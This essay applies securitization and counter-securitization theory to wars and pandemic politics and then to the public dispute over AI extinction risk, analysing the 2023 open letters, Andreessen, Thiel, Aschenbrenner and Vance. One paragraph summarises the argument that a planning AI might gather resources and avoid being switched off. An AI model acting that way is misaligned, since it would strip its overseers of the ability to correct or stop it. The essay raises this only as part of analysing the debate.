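# Counter-securitization and competing threat framings of AI

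## How threat claims are made and countered: the war in Afghanistan

Securitization, a term from international relations, is the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, serious enough to justify measures outside normal politics. A government has securitized terrorism if it convinces its citizens that terrorism endangers the nation and then gains surveillance powers they would ordinarily refuse it. One way to resist this is counter-securitization, in which opponents respond with a threat claim of their own, often naming the people who raised the alarm as the real danger.

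Scholars have developed the idea of counter-securitization mostly by studying wars, elections and the COVID-19 pandemic. The best-known case is the war in Afghanistan. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) can take the same form. Some people warn that AI could end human life, and some of their opponents reply that the warnings are themselves the danger. Researchers have written about AI in terms of securitization, but apparently none has yet used the word counter-securitization for it. The theory behind both terms began as a complaint about the word "security".

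### The Copenhagen School

Security used to mean the military defence of the state. By the 1980s many scholars wanted the word to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well. Ole Wæver, a researcher at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, had doubts about this. He argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that the word still carries its older associations. When pollution is called a security problem, people start to picture an enemy and look to the state for defence, which may not help with pollution.

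Wæver proposed treating "security" as a speech act. The philosopher J. L. Austin had shown that people can use words to perform actions as well as to describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. In the same way, an official who calls something a security matter is claiming a special right to deal with it by whatever means are necessary.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in *Security* (1998), and other scholars began calling the group the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, describes its parts. First, a speaker, usually someone with power or standing, such as a minister, declares that something is an existential threat, meaning that if nobody stops it, nothing else will matter. The speaker also has to say what is in danger, known as the referent object.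 This is often the state, but it can be a religious community, an industry or even a local species. The speaker then demands extraordinary measures that ordinary rules would forbid or delay, such as suspending civil rights.

The audience, which may be the public or a small circle of politicians or officers, then decides whether to accept the claim. Securitization requires the relevant audience's acceptance, and until then the speaker has made only a securitizing move.

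None of this depends on whether the threat is real. Far more people die each year in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance while treating road deaths as a fact of life. Researchers who use the theory want to know how terrorism came to justify such measures. Wæver rejected measuring national security against some "real or true yardstick". Securitized threats can still be real, since a virus kills people whether or not anyone securitizes it. Describing a warning as a securitizing move does not criticize the person who gave it.

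A speaker who invokes security takes a risk, because the move can fail. Wæver's example is the fall of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades they had treated unwanted change as a threat to the survival of the system. In a crisis, the party would replace its leader, and the new one would win back the elite by calling for order. In 1989 the elites had lost confidence in themselves, and nobody wanted to make that call.

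Threat claims can also fail for more everyday reasons. Kaunert and Khan (2024), in *Securitization and Counter-Securitization of Militancy in Pakistan After 9/11*, collect several from earlier scholars: the speaker may strike the wrong tone for the setting, lack authority on the subject, or pick a threat that does not lend itself to securitization. They also borrow the political scientist Mark Salter's distinction between the threat and the proposed remedy. An audience judges both and can accept one without the other. For example, a parliament might agree that a danger is grave and still vote down the emergency law.

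The audience is also the theory's weak point. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. The 1998 book gave that decision to the audience but did not make it easy to tell which audience counts. Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka complained in 2016 that researchers will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another while this remains vague. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* starts from that complaint. The problem is serious in the case of Afghanistan and will be for AI, where voters, legislators, officials and company staff may all hear the same warning.

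Macrosecuritization is securitization on a scale above the state. Its referent object can be humanity itself, as in the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives about the risk of extinction. National securitization has one nation or its allies as the referent object. Most securitization happens between states, or between groups of roughly that kind. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, explained this partly by audiences. Nations readily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect something as large as the international system has trouble finding people to persuade. The political scientist Nathan Sears later built a theory of why attempts at macrosecuritization fail.

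The two scales can conflict. Communist China entered the Cold War firmly in the Soviet camp. By the 1960s, as Bourbeau and Vuori recount in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*, Mao Zedong was presenting Soviet "revisionism" as a threat to the Chinese Communist Party's survival. This threat claim, closer to home than the worldwide struggle between the two blocs, led one of the largest members to break away.

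### Afghanistan after 2001

Holger Stritzel and Sean Chang published the pioneering study of counter-securitization in *Security Dialogue* in 2015. They defined counter-securitization as "a move of resistance against a securitizing move" (quoted in Aistrope and Gaudino, *Conspiracy theory as counter-securitization*, 2026).

Kaunert and Khan argue that the United States and its NATO allies made the first threat claim after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that it did not succeed in Afghanistan because they failed to bring in the Afghan people as an audience. In their account, this gave an opening to the Taliban, the Islamist movement that the invasion had driven from power. The Taliban ran their own campaign against the foreign forces and the new Afghan government. They presented themselves as the Afghan people's authorised speaker, meaning someone an audience accepts as entitled to say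 what threatens it.

*(Re)reading Afghanistan through the Lens of Securitisation Theory* (Stritzel, 2021) describes in more detail how the Western side lost its audience among Afghans. The United States had fought alongside the militias of the Northern Alliance, which then dominated the 2001 talks in Bonn on the country's future. The Taliban had no seat at the talks, and Pashtuns in the south and east felt shut out of the government that followed. Harassment made this worse, as villagers who did not pay bribes faced false imprisonment as Taliban sympathisers. Foreign donors put in more than $100 billion over the years, but very large amounts went astray, and many Afghans came to see the government in Kabul as corrupt and useless.

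Settling disputes gave the Taliban important evidence for their claim to speak for Afghans. State courts often sat only in district or provincial centres, which were costly to reach from the countryside, and bribes often decided cases. The Taliban offered to resolve disputes nearby, in a way that villagers found quick and fair.

The Taliban's countermove included every part of the Copenhagen School's account. The threat, as the Taliban described it, was a conspiracy of enemies in which an incompetent, corrupt puppet government took its instructions from foreigners. The referent objects included Islam, the Afghan way of life, people's own safety and communities' freedom to run their own affairs. The remedy was an armed insurgency, which the Taliban presented as jihad. They reached their audience through letters left at night, chants and poems, often in the local dialect. Good local intelligence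 let them work in grievances that people in a given village already had, such as a stray air strike or a night raid.

Western forces tried to win the audience back. They set up small radio stations for particular areas, spent more money locally, and announced that only Afghan forces, with the support of local authorities, would enter Afghan homes. Major Jim Grant, an American officer, proposed working "one tribe at a time". Stritzel judged that none of these efforts produced lasting practices that resonated with the population.

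Stritzel later wrote that the 2015 reading, which describes two opposing sides, can appear "overly dichotomous" because it picks out one central dynamic from many. The two sides overlapped in practice. Some Taliban fighters escaped disarmament by joining anti-Taliban militias that the United States was paying for. The Taliban made much of their advance through local deals and bargaining, and many of their members belonged to the communities they were trying to control.

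Fear also makes it hard to tell whether Afghans accepted the Taliban's threat claim. The Taliban kidnapped and murdered officials, interpreters, suspected informers and people who simply refused to collaborate. Stritzel treats this as part of the message, since each killing showed that the government could protect nobody, and each military success suggested that Afghans had better join the winning side. The theory's test of success is acceptance, but a villager who goes along with the Taliban after a neighbour's murder may only be submitting. Stritzel himself says that the Taliban aimed mainly at control. The case is therefore good evidence of how a countermove works, but much weaker evidence that the countermove persuaded people.

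Afghanistan is also a difficult case for the theory. The Copenhagen School assumed a normal politics with rules that an emergency can suspend, and Afghanistan had little of that. The Taliban used threat claims to build a rival government, not to get permission to break the rules. When Stritzel wrote, he knew of only one article that had applied securitization theory to the country in any detail, his own with Chang. The literature has since grown to include *Reconceptualizing Securitization in Afghanistan* (Sahar and Kaunert, 2025), which examines how the Afghan state itself securitized ethnic groups.

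Events in Pakistan followed a similar course. Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled the country, joined the American war after 2001 and told Pakistanis that religious extremism endangered them. Kaunert and Khan argue that he was really addressing Western leaders. People in the tribal areas had heard for years that fighting foreign forces in Afghanistan was a religious duty, and Musharraf sent in the army before he had persuaded them otherwise. The Taliban and some religious and political leaders replied that the threat came from the United States, NATO and Musharraf's own government. Kaunert and Khan conclude that securitization is more likely to fail when a ruler uses it to shore up his own regime. That is plausible, though some of their evidence about Musharraf's motives comes from Imran Khan, a political rival.

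### How far the term stretches

Stritzel and Chang's definition requires only "resistance", and later writers have interpreted it in different ways. Kaunert and Khan use it broadly. One of their examples is Sweden in 2015, when the government securitized the arrival of refugees. The Church of Sweden and other civil society groups responded by pointing to the financial, organisational and cosmopolitan benefits of helping people in need. This was opposition, but as Kaunert and Khan describe it, it included no claim about a threat.

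A quite different case on the same list comes from Malaysia's 2018 election. The ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, presented "fake news" as a danger to national security, and the opposition replied that the real danger was Barisan Nasional's conduct. This reply fits Aistrope and Gaudino's narrow use of "counter-securitization", which means recasting the first speakers as the actual threat. The later article by Kaunert and Khan, *When Securitisation Meets Resistance*, applies the term to the struggle over how to describe the violent protests that followed Imran Khan's arrest in May 2023.

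Aistrope and Gaudino develop the narrow use through Britain's experience of COVID-19. They analysed 139 articles from *The Times* and *The Independent*, plus nine government communications, covering January 2020 to March 2022. They found that British politicians securitized both the virus and conspiracy theories about it. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, called opponents of vaccination "a deadly threat". The government directed an army information warfare unit, which had previously worked against Islamic State, at online campaigners who said the pandemic was bogus. Labour, then in opposition, wanted emergency legislation against companies that failed to remove anti-vaccine material.

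Some of the activists countered that the virus was a hoax or a tool, and that the real danger was a global elite that wanted to control the population. They said that children and people's freedom over their own bodies needed protecting. Protesters compared the restrictions to Nazi rule, and vandals attacked at least 90 mobile phone masts because they believed 5G signals spread the disease. Newspapers tend to report the loudest people at a rally, so the study is better evidence of what activists claimed than of how many Britons believed them.

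Aistrope and Gaudino borrow a distinction from the political scientist Juha Vuori between "underdogs", who can only resist security policy, and "top-dogs", who have enough standing to change it. The activists were underdogs and had no power to abolish the restrictions. Conservative members of parliament had some power to do so, and in December 2021 almost half of the party's backbenchers voted against a rule that would let people into big indoor events only if they could prove that they had had their vaccinations or had tested negative.

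Even the narrow definition is hard to apply here. Aistrope and Gaudino discuss the politicians under the heading of counter-securitization, but they also describe some of them as trying to return the pandemic to ordinary political debate, which is a different kind of reply. They also observe that conspiracy theorists often cast elites as a threat long before those elites have noticed them. It is hard to see what such a claim counters unless an earlier official claim provoked it.

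### Telling the replies apart

The loosest use of "counter-securitization" is too broad. If praising the benefits of refugees counts, then so does every objection to an emergency measure, and the term means no more than "opposition". It is more useful to keep the term for people who resist a securitizing move with a rival threat claim, and to reserve its narrow sense for those who name the first speaker as the real threat. Two other kinds of reply then need their own names.

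Desecuritization means returning an issue to normal politics, or arguing that it belongs there. Wæver generally preferred this outcome, which he summed up as "less security, more politics". Critics answer that some dangers, such as climate change, are so grave that governments should treat them as emergencies. Kaunert and Khan follow Salter in treating desecuritization as the reversal of a successful securitization, while Bourbeau and Vuori argue that people can also desecuritize by rebutting a threat claim before it takes hold. The broader definition is more useful for a dispute that nobody has yet won.

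Competing securitization is a threat claim about the same issue as another claim, but with a different threat or a different referent object. It need not attack anyone. A finance minister who warned in 2020 that mass bankruptcy would ruin the country would have been making such a claim without suggesting that the health minister was dangerous. Competing securitization overlaps with desecuritization, because stressing a competing threat is also a way to push the first one off the agenda, a tactic for which Bourbeau and Vuori cite de Wilde. Whether it also counts as counter-securitization depends on its purpose. If the finance minister had raised the alarm about bankruptcy to defeat a lockdown, that would have been counter-securitization in the wider sense, but not in the narrow one.

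The five questions below are a working test, in the theory's terms, for telling one reply from another. None of these scholars offers such a checklist.

1. Does the reply answer an earlier move? If nobody had made a threat claim before, the speaker is starting a securitization, not countering one. Two warnings that grew up separately may compete without either being an answer to the other.

2. Whom or what does the speaker name as the threat? This usually settles the label. The Malaysian opposition named the government that had made the first claim, so its reply was counter-securitization in the narrow sense. The Church of Sweden named no threat, so its reply sits closer to desecuritization. Calling a policy mistaken, or even harmful, is not enough. The speaker has to claim that something's survival is at stake.

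3. What does the speaker want to protect? Both sides in Malaysia claimed to be defending national security. In Britain the government spoke of public health and its opponents of bodily freedom, so each side could reject the other's threat and also the other's idea of what mattered most.

4. What measures does the speaker ask for? A request for debate, a vote or the repeal of emergency powers points towards desecuritization. The Taliban wanted armed struggle. Speakers often mix the two, and a politician who describes opponents as a mortal danger while asking only for an ordinary vote belongs somewhere in between.

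5. Who accepts it? The answer shows whether a reply worked, and has no bearing on which kind of reply it was. It also needs asking separately for each audience. Musharraf convinced Washington that he alone stood between Islamist militants and Pakistan's nuclear weapons, in the same years that he was failing to convince the people of Waziristan that the militants were a threat to them.

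## The 2023 extinction warning and the accelerationist reply

The public argument over whether AI could end human life took shape in the spring of 2023. In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. Days later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had helped found the institute. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

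The signatories framed the threat as a series of questions, some about propaganda and lost jobs. Others went much further, asking whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories never used the word "extinction", but their referent object was humanity and its control of its own civilization. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause quickly. Although they described a danger to the whole species, most of their other requests were for ordinary regulation, such as new agencies, outside audits and liability for harm. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market.

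The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence warning on 30 May. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

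Few people had more authority to speak on AI than the signatories, but several of them were building the technology they warned about, and their opponents soon used this against them. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war put AI next to two dangers that most governments already treated as matters of survival. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19, which was still a recent memory, and argued that it was not too early to prepare for AI.

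The statement proposes no measures. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to raise. Leaving out remedies made it easier for people who disagreed about them to sign. It also left the securitizing move incomplete by the Copenhagen School's standard, because an audience could agree with the whole statement without being asked to permit anything. At least one study of AI discourse nevertheless classes the statement as macrosecuritization, since the referent object is humanity. The Future of Life Institute did propose a measure in September 2025, in a statement that has drawn more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports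 it.

### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, who developed an early web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied a week after the extinction statement with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which starts by denying that there is a threat. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He adds that the fear of extinction is unscientific because nobody has said what evidence would disprove it.

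Andreessen then divides the people who want regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if new rules kept start-ups and open-source developers out of the market. He says the Bootleggers usually win, as he thinks the big banks did after the financial reform of 2010. So far he is opposing regulation without claiming a rival threat, because regulation that helps large companies is bad policy but doesn't endanger anyone's survival.

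Andreessen then turns to the believers' demands, which he says include a ban on AI, airstrikes on data centres and even nuclear war. He says that their caution may require "large amounts of physical violence and death", calls "AI risk" a cult and mentions the Manson Family. Later he argues that AI is so easy to copy that only a world government watching every computer could stop it, and that under such oppression "we would not have a society left to protect". He thus presents the warning itself as a threat to society's survival, which makes this part of the essay counter-securitization in the narrow sense.

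Other parts of the same essay fit other labels. When Andreessen writes that existing criminal law already covers nearly everything a bad person could do with AI, he is arguing for desecuritization. On a16z's website, the essay ends with the "single greatest risk", that China wins global dominance in AI. He believes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to export it along with its 5G networks and loans. His remedy is to develop AI as hard as possible, which he compares to Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy. Here he names a different referent object, the Western way of life, and doesn't accuse anyone who warned about extinction, so this is a competing securitization. Because he uses the threat from China as a reason to reject restrictions, it is also counter-securitization in the wider sense.

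Andreessen's link about airstrikes leads to a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought the open letter did not go nearly far enough. Neither the letter nor the extinction statement called for force. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as typical when he is about as extreme as critics of AI get. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thinks Andreessen calls people names instead of answering the question of whether it could. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, written by an investor for Point Nine, makes the same complaint.

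The usual answer to the toaster argument is that a machine need not be alive to be dangerous. A chess program has no desires in the ordinary sense, but it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which the open letter cites, extends the point to systems that can plan in the real world. Such a system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Whether real systems would behave this way depends on how they are trained, and calling them code does not settle it. The complaint about evidence is fairer, since nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but governments also plan for nuclear war without being able to run an experiment on it.

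In October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) dropped most of the argument about whether AI is dangerous and focused on the harm of slowing it down. In it, Andreessen declares his belief in accelerationism, broadly the view that AI should advance as fast as possible because slowing it does more harm than good. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so any slowdown will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says has run for sixty years "against technology and against life". The manifesto mentions "autocratic rivals" but does not name China.

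Andreessen says in the manifesto that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, which makes it slightly hard to classify. But he also calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, which implies that the people who want to slow AI down are to blame. The manifesto is best read as counter-securitization in the narrow sense, except that the threat it names is a doctrine rather than the people who hold it. Andreessen demands no emergency powers and invites readers to become allies.

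The charge of murder is partly reasonable, because if AI will save lives, delaying it will lead to deaths. How much that matters depends on the size of the extinction risk. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI will one day prevent half of those deaths, and a six-month pause postpones that day by six months, the pause would lead to about 15 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative, and an opponent could reply that a pause would not lower the risk at all. But someone who thinks the risk is real cannot skip the calculation. Andreessen can, because he has already put the risk at zero, so his charge of murder depends on the toaster argument being right.

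Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to be a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI. Mollman (2023) had reported in July that Andreessen's conversations about AI policy in Washington went differently once China came up. If so, officials responded more readily to the competing threat from China than to a debate about whether machines can want things. Andreessen's access does not show that officials accepted his argument, and Schumer was also listening to the other side.

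### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before it ends. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which draws on recordings, describes how Thiel thinks such a ruler could take power today, "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. Frightened people would accept a world state strong enough to halt dangerous science, and would then be unable to escape it. Thiel thinks parts of this state already exist in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions systems.

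Thiel accuses Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg of helping to bring about a world tyranny. He calls them "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, in his view, they "argue for world government to stop science". This is the clearest case of narrow counter-securitization in the dispute, because Thiel answers an earlier threat claim by casting the people who made it as servants of what he considers the real threat. His referent object is also as large as theirs, since a world tyranny would leave nobody outside it. His warning is therefore a rival macrosecuritization, unlike Andreessen's warning about China, which is about protecting one group of nations from another.

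Thiel's account has some of the same gaps as the extinction statement. He declined to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told his listeners to think for themselves. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also regards the legionnaires as naive people who do not know whom they are serving, a milder accusation than the word "legionnaire" suggests.

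In an earlier interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel weighed the fear of Armageddon against the danger of a one-world government and treated both as serious. Someone could believe everything in the extinction statement and still share his worry about world government. The two sides disagree about whether restraining AI requires one. The Center for AI Safety points to nuclear weapons, where countries have cooperated to reduce the risk of war without merging into one state. Andreessen would reply that code, unlike plutonium, is everywhere. The open letter's signatories wanted to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, which are much easier to find than copies of a program. That would be far less intrusive than watching every computer, but rival governments would still need to trust each other's inspections.

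In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal, that presents the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses existential risk to justify global regulation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival that month, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists because the pope's calls to regulate AI would slow American companies. The National Catholic Reporter wrote, more strongly, that Thiel had called the pope a Chinese communist agent. In either version, Thiel turned Andreessen's argument about China into an accusation against a particular person who had asked for restraint.

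Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theory ends the debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a regulation with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist. He also notes that the theory suits Thiel's investments, though he does not doubt that Thiel is sincere. One could similarly suspect Andreessen, who accuses others of promoting regulation for profit and whose firm invests in AI companies. A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

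There is little evidence about how many people Thiel has convinced. Lichtenberg credits him with a language that appeals to both technology founders and religious conservatives. Thiel also paid for much of the Senate campaign of J.D. Vance, now vice president. But he complained in the lectures that Vance was "too close to the Pope", so even Vance may not be receptive to his views.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

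Other critics think the warning helps AI companies, even though it seems directed against them. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated decisions. Tobacco companies fought regulation in the 1950s by asking for more research into the harm they were doing. AI executives, he argues, talk about enormous future harm instead, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

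His main example is the European Union's AI Act, which politicians were still negotiating in 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the Act. He also observes that none of the executives who had called for a pause actually paused.

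Part of this argument matches Andreessen's Bootlegger theory, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has since made a similar charge of "regulatory capture". But Andreessen wants fewer rules, while Kayser-Bril wants rules for the harms that people already suffer. Kayser-Bril's reply is closest to desecuritization on the five-question test. He accuses the executives of deceit but does not describe them as a threat to anyone's survival, and he wants politicians to go back to regulating documented problems.

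The evidence that the industry planned this is thin, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret meeting. Non-profits organised both warnings, although he describes the May statement as a letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They also asked for audits and liability, which people trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to request. The companies' failure to pause is stronger evidence that they were insincere, but fear of losing a race could also explain it. A company that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals and make nobody safer, which is why the signatories asked for a pause that included "all key actors".

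Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Kayser-Bril's other claim, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, in three survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

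This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It does less to answer Kayser-Bril, whose complaint is mostly about politicians. Members of a parliament have limited time, and they could care about deepfakes as much as ever but spend the session on something else. A survey of people's attitudes after they read headlines would not detect that shift. Kayser-Bril's evidence is the order of von der Leyen's actions, and she may have wanted a weaker Act for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete.

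The people who issued the warnings had tried to avoid choosing between present harms and future risks. The open letter covers propaganda and jobs as well as loss of control, and its references include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of language models. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harm AI is already doing. The one sentence that politicians later quoted left all of this out.

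## AI as a race with China

Andreessen repeated an established argument when he warned in 2023 that China might dominate AI globally. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when China's State Council announced a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies soon put those fears to use. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One official later decided the claim was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about Facebook's handling of personal data that limits on facial recognition would leave American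 companies behind Chinese ones.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, gave the argument official standing. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, which in 2021 asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

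Parts of the government still talked about AI differently. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat" and "adversary", and counted how often each appeared. In the commission's report, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission used the language of threats, which identifies an enemy and justifies extraordinary measures, while Biden's order used the language of risk, which treats a danger as something for officials to monitor and manage.

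Some of this contrast comes from the kinds of document the researchers compared. Congress had asked the commission about national security, and an executive order is mostly instructions to agencies, so it is bound to contain a lot of regulation. The researchers chose the texts themselves, and 25 are too few to describe a whole government. They submitted the article in November 2024, before Donald Trump's second term. They suspect that Republican administrations prefer the language of threats, but they call their evidence inconclusive. They also cannot tell from counting codes whether any audience accepted the framings.

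Most of the scientific texts in the study treat humanity as the referent object. One exception is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI that is smarter than people. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gives the essay's publication date as 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects an "intelligence explosion", in which automated researchers improve AI so quickly that superintelligence follows within a few years. He writes that things could easily go wrong during the explosion and that failure "could easily be catastrophic".

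Aschenbrenner is at least as worried about who builds superintelligence first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, he compares superintelligence to the technology that decided the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at 20 or 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because the AI would do decades of weapons research in that time. He thinks it might even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

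Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders, but robots would obey. He says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he cites its mass surveillance and its detention of a million Uyghurs as reasons not to risk letting it gain this power. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and a free society can correct its mistakes, not simply because he thinks American values are better.

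The argument about safety is the most original part of the chapter. If the United States is only two months ahead, it will rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of losing. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to make sure its systems were under control. Once China could see that it had lost, Washington would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on dangerous uses.

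Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a treaty before then "fanciful". He argues that the nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a country that cheats could win outright. He therefore wants the US government to protect AI companies' secrets from Chinese spies and ensure that the largest data centres are in the United States. He expects the government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

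Aschenbrenner's essay is mainly a competing securitization by the five-question test. Its referent object is the "free world", and the threat is a Chinese Communist Party armed with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner accepts most of what the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement feared, and he does not say that they endanger anyone. In the conclusion, *Parting Thoughts*, he credits the "doomers" with having seen AGI coming but criticizes their proposals as naive. He is harsher about accelerationists, who he thinks can deny the risks only by denying that AGI is coming. He also argues that the threat from China rules out a pause, which is counter-securitization in the wider sense, like Andreessen's warning about China.

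This is a stronger case for racing than Andreessen's because it starts from the other side's premise. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the signatories believe, it matters a great deal who controls it and how much time they have. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, offers a less speculative version of the argument. It presents AI as part of the industrial base on which economic and military power rest. On that view, a country that falls behind will be poorer and weaker even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. But this version gives no reason to think that second place would be fatal, so it supports a strong industrial policy better than it supports emergency measures.

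### Safety rules as a handicap

J.D. Vance took a different position at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) noted that he also said safety concerns did not all "go out the window". Vance promised to stop authoritarian regimes from using stolen AI to strengthen their armies, though he did not name China.

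Vance treated the AI industry as the referent object, the thing under threat, and used that threat to argue against people who had warned about AI. This part of the speech is therefore counter-securitization in the wider sense. It does not meet the narrow sense, because he described his opponents as too timid rather than dangerous, and his remedy, fewer rules, was ordinary politics. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted much more government control over AI companies and was prepared to slow down at the critical moment.

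The Trump administration turned Vance's position into policy that July. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its section on regulation (reprinted as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and tells federal agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective.

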